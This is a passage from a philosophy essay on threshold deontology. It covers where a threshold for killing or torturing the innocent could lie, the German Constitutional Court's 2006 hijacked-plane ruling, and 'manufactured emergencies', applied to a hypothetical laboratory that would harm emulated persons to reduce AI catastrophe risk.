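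Moore may think that the exact figure seldom matters. He wrote in 2010 that the threshold for torturing an innocent person is very high, and that almost no decision a real interrogator faces, and perhaps none, will reach it (quoted in Cook 2017, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*). If he is right, interrogators can safely act as absolutists would. Researchers who study catastrophic risk cannot rely on the same reasoning, because the number of people at stake is always enormous and they can always say that their case is the exception.

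### What each person stands to lose

Judith Jarvis Thomson offers the kind of measure that Moore needs. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) argues that a claim, which is a right that one person holds against another, is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for the person who holds it. Suppose a kick in the shin would bruise one man but kill another, who has a rare disease. Both have a claim not to be kicked, but the second man's is far more stringent.

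She then proposes that infringing a claim is permissible only if it would be sufficiently much better for those who benefit than respecting the claim would be for the person who holds it. The threshold therefore slides, because a more stringent claim requires a greater benefit to override it. One may bruise a man's shin to save four lives, but a surgeon may not cut up his healthy patient for the same net gain.

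It also partly answers Ellis's diagnosis. Thomson measures both sides by how good or bad things would be for particular people, so the victim's loss and the hostages' gain can be compared on the same scale, as the excuses for speeding can. But this shared measure does not determine how much the gain must exceed the loss. Thomson requires the benefit to be "sufficiently much" greater, and says that no single size will do for every claim. She doubts that a theory of rights could supply an exact general formula, because whether a person may infringe a claim also depends on such things as the claims of third parties and whether there is a harmless way to get the same result. Even with those complications set aside, someone could accept everything she says about stringency and still not know whether to put the cutoff at Act 50 or Act 300.

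Thomson's preferred answer is that murder has no cutoff. She points out that many tiny benefits cannot add up to justify a serious harm. For example, it would be wrong to kill someone to spare billions of people a minor headache. To explain this, she proposes the High-Threshold Thesis, under which infringing a claim is permissible only if at least one person's gain would be enough on its own to justify it. Saving one person's life can justify kicking a man in the shin, but no benefit to one person can justify killing another, so no number of people saved can justify it either. On this view, every act in Ellis's series is wrong, from Act 1 to Act 400, and Act 1,000,000,000 would be wrong too. Thomson says the same of blinding people and of cutting off their legs.

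Thomson knows that many readers will get nervous when the numbers reach the billions. She suspects they are really thinking that the victim ought to volunteer. Perhaps the victim should, she says, but people ought to give blood too, and that does not permit anyone to take it by force. This reply is too quick, because a person can think it permissible to kill one to save a billion without any view on whether the one ought to volunteer. A person can think so even of a small child, who has no duty to volunteer for anything. Thomson does not rest her later arguments on the thesis, and adds that people who reject it must explain in some other way why the headaches do not justify a killing.

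The thesis would rule out the example programme. Thomson also allows that a good enough chance of a benefit can justify infringing a claim. She calls such a chance an advantage, and measures it by multiplying the size of the benefit by the increase in its probability. On the revised thesis, at least one person's advantage must be large enough to justify the infringement on its own. The programme reduces the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million for each person on Earth. It would be absurd to torture and kill someone to reduce one other person's risk of death by that much, and on Thomson's view it makes no difference that 8 billion people would gain equally.

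Samantha Brennan looks for a middle way, on which the number of beneficiaries matters but not every benefit counts. In *Thresholds for Rights*, Brennan (1995) proposes three requirements for infringing a right, which Cook describes in order to criticize them. First, the total at stake must reach a certain level. Second, each beneficiary must have at least some minimum at stake, or their benefit does not count towards the total. Third, at least one beneficiary must have as much at stake as the person whose right is infringed. So preventing a million headaches would contribute nothing towards justifying a murder, but preventing a thousand deaths might be enough.

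Cook objects that the requirement about the single beneficiary has strange results. Suppose that a million people will lose their thumbs unless someone removes one person's arm. Losing an arm is worse than losing a thumb, so none of the million has as much at stake as the victim, and saving their thumbs cannot justify the operation. But if the operation would also save one other person's arm, saving the million thumbs can make it permissible, and one extra arm seems too small a change to make that much difference.

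His objection to the minimum is less convincing. He imagines a murder that would prevent a hundred other murders and a million headaches, and argues that the headaches must be at least some further reason in its favour. But if saving fifty lives is already enough to justify the murder, as he supposes, the headaches make no difference to whether it is permissible. A case with 49 lives and a million headaches at stake would test Brennan's view, and many people would find it grotesque if the headaches made the murder permissible.

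Brennan's requirements do not locate the threshold in Ellis's series, as Cook also notes. Every hostage stands to lose a life, just as the victim does, so the requirements about individual beneficiaries are met from Act 1 onwards. Whether the threshold is reached then depends on the total, and the requirements do not specify how large that must be.

### Cook's appeal to common opinion

Cook agrees with Ellis that there is no principled way to weigh a constraint against consequences, but denies that this makes every threshold arbitrary. He argues that threshold deontology is an attempt to systematize common-sense morality. Since common sense gives weight to both constraints and consequences, the way to find out how much weight each has is to ask people.

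Cook begins by replacing the single cutoff with a range. Below the range, one must respect the constraint; above it, one must violate it; within it, one may do either. If the range ran from Act 50 to Act 100, the bystander would have to refuse in Act 49, could do either in Act 75, and would have to commit the murder in Act 101. Cook thinks this matches people's intuitions, which are clear when few lives are at stake, become what he calls fuzzy as the two kinds of reason approach equal weight, and become clear again when the number is very large. The range starts where people's intuitions, on average, become fuzzy and ends where they stop being so.

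Cook calls this solution democratic. He would apply it separately to each culture, and he doubts that one culture's threshold could be closer to the moral truth than another's. Alexander wrote that even if nearly everyone favoured a threshold of 56 lives, he would want a deeper explanation of why their intuition should settle the matter. Cook replies that none is needed, because the theory only aims to systematize the intuitions. Ellis makes the point that people must be able to criticize their own society's morality. Cook answers that they can, and that the threshold will move if they persuade enough others.

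That answer does not quite meet the objection. A reformer who thinks her society permits torture too readily means that the average opinion is mistaken now, not that it will be different in thirty years. On Cook's account she is wrong by definition until she has won people over, at which point she becomes right. He could avoid this by treating intuitions as evidence about where the threshold lies, as eyewitness reports are evidence about an accident, and at one point he seems to have something like this in mind. But then something other than the intuitions must determine where the threshold lies, and he still has to answer Ellis's question about what puts it in one place and not another.

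Being unsure whether a murder is wrong does not show that it is permissible, just as a juror's uncertainty about a defendant's guilt does not show that he is halfway between guilt and innocence. When people's intuitions become fuzzy, they are typically unsure whether the murder is wrong, yet Cook infers that in those cases it is permissible either to commit it or to refuse.

Cook does not say which kind of average to use, and common sense does not settle the question. If three people put the threshold for murder at 10, 100 and 10,000 lives, the mean is 3,370 and the median is 100. Cook would leave out committed absolutists, who would reject every number, and committed consequentialists, who would accept very low ones, because he considers their views contrary to common sense. This requires deciding what common sense is before consulting anyone, and if many ordinary people lean towards one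 of these views, leaving them out will change the result.

### Experiments on sacrificing one to save many

Psychologists have asked a great many people about cases like these, usually to learn how moral judgement works rather than to locate a threshold. A set of dilemmas published in *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014) comes closest to what Cook needs. Each dilemma is a choice between killing one person and letting a larger number die, and the number saved falls into one of four bands: 5 to 10 people, 11 to 50, 100 to 150, and thousands or "masses". The paper explains that if people care about outcomes, they should accept the killing more readily as the number grows, but if their judgement is purely deontological, the number should make no difference. Researchers could use the set to look for the point where the benefits begin to outweigh the killing.

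The bands are too coarse to locate that point precisely. Cook's illustrative range of 50 to 100 lives falls in a gap between two bands, and the Stanford entry's figure of a thousand falls in another gap. The designers also removed dilemmas about lying and stealing, because people may judge these offences less severely when killings appear in the same set. That was sensible for their purposes, but if the answers depend on which other questions a researcher asks, it is unclear which set would reveal the threshold Cook is looking for.

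Another method presents each dilemma in two versions. According to *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, the benefits of the harmful act arguably outweigh the harm in the "incongruent" version but do not in the "congruent" one. In one of the paper's incongruent dilemmas, a firefighter can save five people trapped in a burning building only by breaking a wall in a way that will kill a sixth. In a 2020 study, *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, participants on average accepted the harm 56.8 percent of the time in incongruent dilemmas and 23.9 percent of the time in congruent ones.

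Consequences made a substantial difference, as a threshold deontologist would expect, though an absolutist would not recommend it. Participants were still far from agreeing, rejecting the harm about 43 percent of the time even when it would arguably have done more good than bad, and accepting it almost a quarter of the time when it would not. Acceptance also varied considerably between dilemmas. These percentages are shares of answers that accepted a particular harm for a particular benefit, not thresholds. The 57 percent could come from a population whose thresholds are nearly all close together or from one deeply divided between absolutists and consequentialists. To tell these apart, researchers would have to take each person through something like Ellis's series and record where, if anywhere, the answer changed.

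Cook expects people in different cultures to agree that constraints are much weightier than consequences, though he admits that he has no data to support this. The largest cross-cultural study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), gives his view some support. It collected 70,000 responses, in ten languages, to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same qualitative pattern of preferences appeared in every country, but its strength differed substantially. If thresholds differ in the same way, then on Cook's account a laboratory could make a gravely wrong experiment on an emulation permissible by moving to another country.

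Intuitions also depend on more than numbers. *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* (2015) kept the number saved at five strangers and changed the identity of the one person who would be harmed. In the trolley case, where the choice is whether to divert the trolley, participants were about evenly divided over harming a stranger. Significantly fewer than half would harm a relative or best friend, and significantly more than half would harm a criminal. In the footbridge case, which traditionally involves pushing someone into the trolley's path, a significant majority refused to harm a stranger.

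Some of these differences may be morally important, such as the one between pushing a person in front of a trolley and diverting it towards him. But few would say that a man's right to life is weaker because the person deciding does not know him. An average of intuitions mixes relevant considerations with irrelevant ones, and separating them requires moral arguments that the average cannot provide. Even the answers that favour saving the greater number may not express concern for the greater good, as *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* (2015) argues. One of its studies, with 283 American participants, included dilemmas in which the person deciding would also be saved, such as smothering one's own baby so that enemy soldiers do not find and kill everyone in hiding.

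Better experiments could establish how many lives it takes to change most people's minds, whether they change abruptly or gradually, and whether they then see the killing as permitted or as required. These results would be useful because a threshold that almost everyone found monstrous would be hard to defend, and a theory that claims to represent common sense should at least describe it accurately. But no survey could show that the respondents' judgments were correct, and Cook sets aside this part of Ellis's challenge.

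### A threshold for harming one emulated person

A laboratory therefore cannot easily justify torturing and deleting an emulation by announcing that the stakes have crossed a threshold. It would first have to assess how bad the experiment is for the emulation, as it would for any other person. Thomson's account helps here because it bases stringency on what the victim suffers and loses, not on what the victim is made of. Common opinion is a much worse guide. If people care less about strangers than about their friends, they may care even less about a stranger who exists as software, and a threshold based on their average intuition would be low for that reason alone. Surveys of that intuition would also probably leave out the emulations themselves.

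The laboratory would also have to say what each beneficiary stands to gain and why the gains may be added together. If Thomson is right that they may not, no number of beneficiaries will be enough. Even if she is wrong, the laboratory needs a reason to think its particular total is large enough, and none of Moore, Thomson, Brennan or Cook has supplied one. This is a bigger problem for the laboratory than for its critics, because deontologists hold that the constraint against torture applies unless something overrides it, so whoever wants to break it has to justify doing so. If the laboratory cannot say why any threshold is correct, it has little basis for claiming that the threshold has been crossed.

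A laboratory could try to avoid the problem by showing that its experiment would pass on any reasonable threshold, but a single trial in the example programme would not. The trial lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a billion, which amounts to eight expected lives saved. It would have to lower the probability by 1 in 160 million to reach Nagel's fifty expected lives, and by 1 in 8 million to reach a thousand. Fifty and a thousand are only examples, but defending the trial would require a threshold of eight lives or fewer, barely above the surgeon's five.

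The programme as a whole, which would save 8,000 lives in expectation and have 1,000 victims, is less clear. It passes a fixed threshold of either fifty or a thousand lives. If the threshold rises in proportion to the number of victims, the programme would need to save 50,000 expected lives even at Nagel's figure of fifty, so it fails at both figures. The verdict therefore depends on whether the threshold is fixed or sliding, whichever of the two figures is used.

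## The German ruling on hijacked planes: rights without a threshold

An absolutist does not have to say where the threshold lies, because absolutism has none. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to this position in 2006. It held that parliament could not authorise the state to shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent passengers aboard to save people on the ground, and it did not make this depend on how many other people would die.

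### What the law allowed

Germany passed the law after two incidents. On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States, killing more than 3,000 people. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled the banking district of Frankfurt and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. About half an hour after the hijacking began, it became clear that he was a confused man acting alone. He landed once his demands had been met and did not resist arrest.

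According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (1 BvR 357/05), section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act let the armed forces shoot down a plane as a last resort. They first had to check the plane and try to warn and divert it. They could then force it off course, force it to land, threaten force or fire warning shots. The defence minister or a deputy could order an attack only if someone evidently meant to use the plane to destroy human lives and nothing else could stop it.

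An earlier and fuller translation from the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) includes the arguments on each side. The Bundestag, the German parliament, defended the law much as a threshold deontologist would, arguing that it let the armed forces kill a smaller number of people to prevent a larger number of deaths, but only in an extreme emergency. The government denied that anyone was weighing lives against lives, and said that the passengers could not be saved anyway. The six people who brought the case, all frequent flyers, replied that the state may not kill people on the grounds that they are fewer than those it hopes to save. The law set a threshold without specifying where it lay, and an association representing soldiers complained that it gave no precise criteria for weighing lives.

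### Why the court struck it down

The court gave two reasons, the first of which concerned the federal government's powers. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, let the armed forces help the federal states deal with disasters, but on the court's reading it did not let them use military weapons. This was enough to make section 14(3) void. Lepsius (2006), in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, points out that parliament could have removed this obstacle by amending the constitution. But the second reason rested on the guarantee of human dignity, which no amendment may affect.

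The Basic Law allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute, but not to limit dignity at all. The court held that a law limiting the right to life must still respect dignity, which generally forbids the state to treat a person as a "mere object". The passengers on a hijacked plane are helpless and cannot escape the state's decision. If the state shot them down to save others, it would treat their lives as if they had no value of their own.

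The court saw no such violation in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. The attackers chose to create the danger and can end it at any time by giving up, so the state treats them as responsible people when it holds them to the consequences. The court was willing to ask whether killing them was proportionate to the lives it would save, but it refused to ask this about killing passengers.

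Critics have objected that shooting down the plane does not use the passengers as a means. *Defending the Indefensible* (2006), a legal commentary, notes that the shootdown would work just as well if the plane had no passengers. An essay for E-International Relations compares the case with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. Their deaths do not help him achieve his purpose, unlike those of civilians whom a terrorist kills to frighten a government.

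This objection seems right. The passengers resemble the one worker on the second track under the test that distinguishes the surgeon from the bystander at the trolley switch. The court could answer that the state can treat people as objects even when they are useful to no one, by deciding that they may be killed. But that answer needs a broader idea of treating someone as an object than the one behind the familiar ban on using people, and it may imply that the bystander acts wrongly too.

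### "Doomed anyway" and the larger number

The argument that the passengers are doomed deserves more sympathy than the court gave it. If the air force shoots the plane down before it reaches its target, the passengers die a few minutes earlier than they otherwise would, and the people on the ground live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists think that merely hastening an imminent death falls outside the constraint against killing. On this view, if a falling man is about to drag his rescuer down with him, the rescuer may cut the rope. Deontologists who object only to using people reject this excuse, since every killing merely hastens a death. But they don't need it here, because shooting down the plane doesn't use the passengers. The court was therefore stricter than either group of deontologists.

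The court replied that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that dying people have weaker rights. Few people would let a surgeon cut up a patient with an hour to live, even to save five others. But a threshold deontologist can agree that the passengers have the same right to life as everyone else and still think that saving enough people would override it, particularly when respecting it gains each passenger only a few minutes.

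The court also doubted that anyone could know that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association told it that interceptors can see little of what is happening on board and that a hijacker's aims can usually only be guessed at until the end. The passengers might also intervene, as those on the fourth plane may have done on 11 September. Lepsius adds that the air force would need about half an hour to reach a suspicious plane, while a plane can cross Germany in an hour. The incident in Frankfurt shows that an apparent attack can turn out to be something else.

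These doubts probably made the case easier to decide, but the court did not base its conclusion on them. It described the uncertainty as an additional problem and called deliberate killing under such a law inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist". That wording suggests the killing would violate the passengers' dignity even if the minister knew all the facts.

The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect the larger number of people on the ground, with wide discretion over how to do so. But the state may use only means that the constitution allows, and the passengers are entitled to protection too. The court therefore treated the ban on killing innocent people as a constraint rather than a goal. As an argument against a threshold, however, this is circular, because the two sides disagree about whether a large enough number of lives could make the means permissible.

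### The question the court left open

One argument for the law was that people may have a duty to give up their lives when this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The court said it did not need to decide whether the Basic Law contains such a duty, because Section 14(3) dealt with accidents and crimes, including the acts of mentally unstable people, and these do not threaten the existence of the state. The court also limited its conclusion to deployments "outside of a state of war".

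Ladiges (2007), in *Comment*, sees a dilemma in this second limit. If the armed forces may not kill innocent people even in war, they cannot defend the country effectively. If they may kill them, dignity has less protection in war than in peace, which is hard to reconcile with calling it inviolable. The same dilemma applies to attacks on the community itself. If the court had held dignity to be beyond all limits, it would have had no reason to leave the question open.

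Leaving the question undecided does not create a catastrophe exception, though. If later judges did find one here, it would depend on the kind of disaster, not the number of deaths. A hijacker who aimed at a full stadium might kill tens of thousands of people without endangering the state, while an attempt to overthrow the constitution might kill very few. Such an exception has a rationale, since people's rights are worth little without institutions to enforce them. But it would be odd to let the state kill innocent people to save its institutions but not to save a city.

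In 2012 the full court allowed the armed forces to use military weapons inside Germany in emergencies of "catastrophic proportions", as DW reported in *Military means on German soil* (2012). The decision concerned which weapons the forces may use and made no exception to the ban on shooting down a hijacked plane, though the forces may fire warning shots.

### Kant, Anscombe and Williams

Absolutism is attractive because it protects each person regardless of what other people need. If officials may kill an innocent person whenever enough others would benefit, everyone's safety depends on how many others officials think would benefit. Absolutism's protection against this is a real advantage, but it does not show that a right without limits is plausible in the worst cases.

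Kant put justice before survival, even in the worst cases. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, is that this is fanatical. The people who would die have lives and rights too, and someone who lets a million of them die to avoid committing one wrong seems to care too much about his own innocence.

An absolutist can try to make the conclusion easier to accept by appealing to the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that two deaths are twice as bad as one, because each person suffers only his or her own death. On this view, a million deaths are not a million times worse than one murder. But if numbers never count, it implausibly follows that there is no reason to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, or even to avoid steering it from one towards five.

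According to the Stanford entry, Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider killing or torturing an innocent person to avert a disaster, because thinking about it is already wrong. Her view has some merit, because a government that plans how to kill its citizens has begun to treat the killing as one policy among others. *Defending the Indefensible* supports the court for a similar reason, arguing that a statute would normalize something that should never be normal.

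The entry dismisses Anscombe's position as absolutism stated impatiently. Her position also gives no help to a minister who has minutes to decide about a hijacked plane. Refusing to think about the choice does not remove it, and if the refusal is correct, somebody must be able to explain why. The German judges had to think about the killing in detail to reach their decision.

Bernard Williams thought that some situations are so terrible that they lie beyond morality, and perhaps beyond reason. He expected that people in such a situation would simply act, and would do what they had to, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a nuclear holocaust. The standard objection, which the Stanford entry also makes, is that people would then have no guidance from morality or reason just when they need it most. And if Williams can say what people would have to do, the question of what to do seems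 to have an answer after all.

The law can accommodate something like his view. The court expressly left open how criminal law should treat a minister or pilot who shot down a plane without authority. *Defending the Indefensible* goes further and holds that officials do have the power to shoot in dire circumstances, and that some number of victims would justify it, but that the official should have to face her conscience and the consequences without the protection of a statute. This is threshold deontology, but with no threshold written into law. It may be a sensible way to handle emergencies, although it gives the person who must act no guidance about when the number is large enough.

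### From passengers to emulations

No court has ruled on an experiment like the example programme, and applying the German reasoning to it goes beyond what the judges considered. The legal right to life might not cover emulations, because the court described it as protecting the "biological and physical existence" of human beings, and an emulation has no biological existence. But if emulations are persons, which is a premise of the programme, most of the court's moral reasons apply to them, and some apply better than they did to the passengers.

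The court's ban on treating people as objects applies more clearly to the laboratory than to the plane. The passengers' deaths would not have helped to save anyone, so the court's critics could reasonably reply that shooting down the plane would not use the passengers as a means. The laboratory cannot make that reply, because it needs the copies for its results. Someone who thinks the court was wrong about the plane can therefore still think that its principle condemns the programme.

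The laboratory also cannot argue that the copies' lives matter less because they are doomed anyway. The passengers would die whatever the state did, but the copies face suffering and deletion only because the laboratory creates them for that purpose. The court's principle protects people once they exist, whatever others had planned for them, so it would protect the copies even though they would otherwise never have existed.

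The laboratory cannot rely on consent either. The court called it a preposterous fiction that passengers agree to be shot down when they choose to board a plane, and the copies have made no choice at all. If the person they were copied from had agreed to the experiment, that agreement would not bind them, because each copy counts as a different person and nobody can waive another adult's right not to be tortured.

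The state's duty to protect life also counts against the laboratory. The court's ban on killing by the state does not apply directly to a private laboratory, but the state must still protect each person from unlawful attack by others, so the authorities would have to protect the copies from the researchers. They would also have to protect the public from dangerous AI, but on the court's reasoning they could not do so by permitting the torture of innocent people.

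The court's doubts about the facts do not apply to the example, which stipulates that the laboratory's estimate is correct. In practice, such doubts would be stronger than in the hijacking case, because it is much harder to know how an experiment will affect the probability of an AI catastrophe than to know what a hijacker intends.

The court did not decide whether people could have a duty to die for the community when an attack threatens to destroy it and its legal order. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would certainly destroy both, but it might be an accident rather than the kind of deliberate attack the court was discussing. If anyone owes the community such a sacrifice, the copies seem to owe it least, because citizens have lived under its protection, while the copies are made in a laboratory, tortured for a year and deleted. Williams's idea also fits the programme poorly, because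 a minister with minutes to decide may have to just act, but researchers who plan a thousand trials in advance have time to give reasons.

Apart from that open question, the court's reasoning rules out the first trial as firmly as the thousandth, so it no longer matters whether the threshold is fixed or sliding. It would also rule out a single trial that was certain to save all 8 billion people, which is much harder to accept. An absolutist would still have to say what to do when an act only might violate someone's rights. The court's reasons give the copies the same standing as anyone else and remove the best excuses for harming them. But those reasons do not show that one person's right could never be overridden, and a threshold deontologist can accept nearly all of them.

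## One life short of the threshold

When the number of people in danger is just below the threshold, endangering one more can look like a way to save everyone. Alexander raised this as an objection to threshold deontology as a whole. The objection applies wherever the threshold lies, so someone who had explained why the cutoff is a thousand lives would still have to answer it.

### Pulling in one more person

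Suppose killing an innocent person becomes permissible when it saves at least 1,000 lives. A bomb is about to kill 999 people in a building, and an officer can stop it only by killing an innocent woman who is somewhere else.

1. With 999 people in danger, the officer may not kill her. If he respects the constraint, all 999 die.
2. A passer-by is standing at a safe distance. The officer tricks him into entering the building.
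3. Now 1,000 people will die unless the officer kills the woman, so killing her is permissible.
4. He kills her and the bomb does not go off. The 999 survive, and so does the passer-by, who is no worse off than if he had stayed outside.

The woman has done nothing to weaken her right to life, and the 999 are in the same danger as before. Yet she dies and they live because one more person walked through a door and joined them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as part of the problem of locating the threshold, since the same result seems to arise wherever the threshold is.

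In Alexander's own version, which Cook quotes, the threshold for torture is 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb, and the police are holding his innocent mother. The police bring the number of people at risk to 100 by luring a man in a wheelchair so close to the bomb that he could not escape in time. They then torture the mother until her son reveals where the bomb is, and everyone survives. The explosion might have injured the man where he was before, but it would not have killed him, so the deception may even have made him better off.

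If the police had told him the truth, he might have gone willingly. But Alexander argues, and Cook agrees, that threshold deontologists should not let volunteers create a threshold, since a crowd could then make torture permissible by walking into danger. It seems to follow that the police may torture the mother if they trick the man but not if they ask him, and a theory that makes lying to him the better option is flawed.

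### Rules against manufactured emergencies

An obvious repair is to treat people who were tricked like volunteers and count neither. The rule would have to exclude only people who are in danger because someone wanted to make the torture permissible. If it excluded everyone endangered by a deliberate act, it would also exclude the hostages, because the terrorist endangered them on purpose.

There is a good reason to accept such a rule for volunteers. Nobody can waive another person's rights, and if a crowd could remove the mother's protection by walking towards a bomb, they would in effect be waiving her rights. This reason does not apply to the man in the wheelchair, who agreed to nothing. Counting his life as worthless because the police deceived him would penalize him for their wrongdoing, so the discount looks ad hoc in his case.

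Cook instead argues that the luring itself is wrong. This is part of his reply to the charge that thresholds have bad results in practice. Without the luring, he argues, the 99 hostages would have died and the man would have risked injury, so the luring saves 99 lives, not 100. It also uses the man as a means to the torture. Since 100 lives are only just enough to justify the torture, they cannot also justify a second wrong.

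Cook's comparison is principled because the threshold was always meant to concern the harm that someone averts by breaking a constraint, and someone who creates a danger and then removes it averts nothing. Taken as a whole, the officer's plan kills one person and saves 999. It stays one life short of the threshold however many passers-by he tricks, and explaining this requires no special rule about emergencies.

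But Cook applies the comparison only to the luring. Once the man is beside the bomb, Cook thinks the police may torture the mother, because 100 people will now die if they don't. On this view, the police have made a greater wrong permissible by committing a lesser one. That seems right for an officer who arrives later and had no part in the deception. But a threshold deontologist should not let the officers who planned it justify torturing the mother by citing a danger they created for that purpose. Few people would let a surgeon who had poisoned five patients cut up a sixth to save them. Under this stricter rule, the man the police tricked will die along with the hostages if nobody else can act. That is a serious drawback, though a threshold deontologist would already have let the other 99 die rather than torture the mother.

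None of these replies helps if the passer-by wanders into the building by himself. Then nobody has manufactured anything, and the officer may kill the woman because a stranger happened to walk in. A blurred threshold would make this less jarring, since one arrival would not clearly change the verdict, though a large group still might.

### After the threshold

Alexander also describes a case in which the number of people in danger falls. The terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in several places, so the police may torture his mother. He soon tells them where to find one hostage. Only 99 are still in danger, so the police apparently have to stop. They have then tortured a woman to save one person, and the other hostages counted only toward the threshold.

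Cook replies that the police should continue. The torture was justified because the whole process would save 100 people, and that remains true until the last hostage is safe. He accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. This answers the case but has the odd consequence that police with one hostage left may go on torturing the mother to save that person, while police in another city who only ever had one hostage to save may not torture anyone.

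The harder problem is how to reason about further victims once the threshold has been reached. The Stanford entry leaves open whether one should then calculate as a consequentialist would, give extra weight to what the agent does, or do something else. There are at least three possible answers:

- On the takeover view, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning applies from then on.
- On the excess view, the first 1,000 lives go towards justifying the first killing, and only the lives beyond them can justify more, at a rate of just over one life per victim.
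- On the per-victim view, the constraint keeps its weight, and each further victim requires another 1,000 lives.

Suppose the bomb threatens 1,005 people. All three views permit killing one person to stop it. Now suppose that stopping it requires killing two people, or ten, and that killing fewer would achieve nothing.

| View | Two victims | Ten victims | Lives needed to justify ten |
|---|---|---|---|
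| Takeover | Permissible, because 1,005 is more than 2 | Permissible, because 1,005 is more than 10 | 1,000 |
| Excess | Permissible, because 5 spare lives outweigh 1 further victim | Wrong, because 5 spare lives do not outweigh 9 further victims | 1,010 |
| Per-victim | Wrong, because 2,000 lives are needed | Wrong, because 10,000 lives are needed | 10,000 |

The takeover view would permit as many as 1,004 killings. Alexander complained that threshold deontology treats people as expendable resources once the threshold is reached, and he is right about this version. The view also permits killing people for their organs, as in the surgeon case. Suppose that killing one person stops the bomb, and that each further killing would provide organs for five hospital patients. Each one would save more people than it kills, so the view permits the second killing and the tenth, even though both would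 have been murder before the bomb threat.

The excess view is hardly more cautious, since nine further victims raise the number of lives required by only ten. It permits the organ harvesting too, because by the tenth victim the killings have saved 1,050 people, and the 50 lives beyond the threshold easily outweigh nine further victims. It also implies that one victim has a right that takes 1,000 lives to override, while the others have almost no right. If the killer kills them all at once, nothing determines which victim has the stronger right.

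The per-victim view is the most faithful to the idea of a constraint, and Johnson's (2019) *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* offers some support for it. Johnson argues that a constraint still applies even when breaking it is permissible. Her example compares Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity, with Janik, who has to kill an innocent bystander to save 10,001. Each saves a net 10,000 lives. Claudia may simply be delighted, but we would worry about Janik's character if he were too. Johnson thinks he should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse, which combines guilt over a terrible act with the knowledge that it was necessary. Because this feeling is fitting, she argues, the victim has not become a mere resource.

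Remorse alone would not protect a second victim. Johnson says that it doesn't affect whether the act is the one to choose, so Janik could kill ten people and feel remorse for each. Her account of why thresholds exist is more useful. She argues that respect for persons includes giving real consideration to everyone affected by a decision, so at some point the people in danger can change what one should do. The second victim has the same claim to that respect as the first. If killing one of them is justified only by saving 1,000 lives, it is hard to see why saving two should justify killing the other.

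Cook seems to agree, since he says that 100 lives can justify one torture but not two. He needs this for another of Alexander's cases, in which the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will make him talk. Cook says that both tortures were wrong if both were necessary, but that only one was wrong if one would have been enough. Alexander asks whose rights the police violated in the second case. Cook answers that the moral harm was "impersonal", a breach of the constraint that wronged neither sibling in particular. That is hard to accept when both siblings have an obvious grievance. It would be better to say that the police wronged both by denying each a fair chance of escaping torture.

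One objection to the per-victim view is that it forbids killing ten people to save 9,999. The original puzzle also recurs at every multiple of the threshold, because killing two people is wrong when 1,999 are in danger and permissible when one more joins them. Defenders of the view therefore still need an answer to manufactured emergencies.

### Adding copies to the endangered group

These cases are about hostages, so applying them to emulations is an extension. Tricking a passer-by takes some effort, whereas a laboratory could copy an emulation with a single command. Suppose an attacker is about to wipe a server running 999 emulations, and the laboratory can save them only by killing an innocent emulation elsewhere. Adding one more copy to the server would bring the number to the threshold of 1,000. The laboratory could as easily add 10,000 copies, which would clear a blurred threshold and,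 on the per-victim view, be enough to permit killing ten victims.

Unlike the man in the wheelchair, the copies would not have existed without the plan. Cook's comparison still gives the same result as before, though the laboratory might say it has done the copies a favour, since they will go on living after the rescue. Without the plan, there would have been no copies to save, so the plan as a whole saves only the original 999.

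Once the copies exist, however, they are persons, and someone who had no part in making them has reason to count them. A laboratory could exploit this by filling the server with copies and leaving the decision to a regulator. If the regulator always counted the copies, laboratories would have an incentive to make more. The regulator should therefore announce in advance that it will ignore copies made for this purpose. That policy would be sensible, but it could fairly be called unjust to any copies that died as a result.

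If the threshold is 1,000 lives and expected lives count in full, the example programme passes on both the takeover view and the excess view. On the excess view, it passes because the 7,000 expected lives above the threshold outnumber the 999 further victims. It fails on the per-victim view, which requires it to save a million expected lives rather than 8,000. The laboratory could close the gap by adding copies to the population at risk, but each copy would add only a millionth of an expected life, so the population would have to grow from 8 billion to a trillion. Running that many copies would be prohibitively expensive. Storing them would be cheaper, but the laboratory would then have to argue that a copy nobody has ever run is already a person who can die.

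A more likely abuse, which Emma's case raised, is that a developer cites a danger it helped to create. A rule against creating emergencies to justify harm would not cover most developers, who build dangerous systems for profit or prestige. A broader rule would forbid developers to cite any danger they helped to create, which fits the special burden that Bradley and Saad place on the front runner. But if only the developer could prevent the catastrophe, billions of people would die under this rule for a mistake they did not make.

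It is more reasonable to require the developer to give up what belongs to it before it harms anyone else, by shutting down its own systems and sacrificing its profits and its lead over its competitors. Only the danger that remained after that could count towards the threshold. The laboratory in the example programme avoids this objection only because other people built the systems that threaten everyone.

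## Two harmful acts that together benefit everyone

A laboratory that runs a thousand trials could describe them as one act or as a thousand. If a moral theory makes the wrongness of the trials depend on which description is used, the theory seems flawed. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, uses this idea to argue against constraints in general. He describes two harmful acts that a deontologist seems bound to condemn, although together they leave everyone better off.

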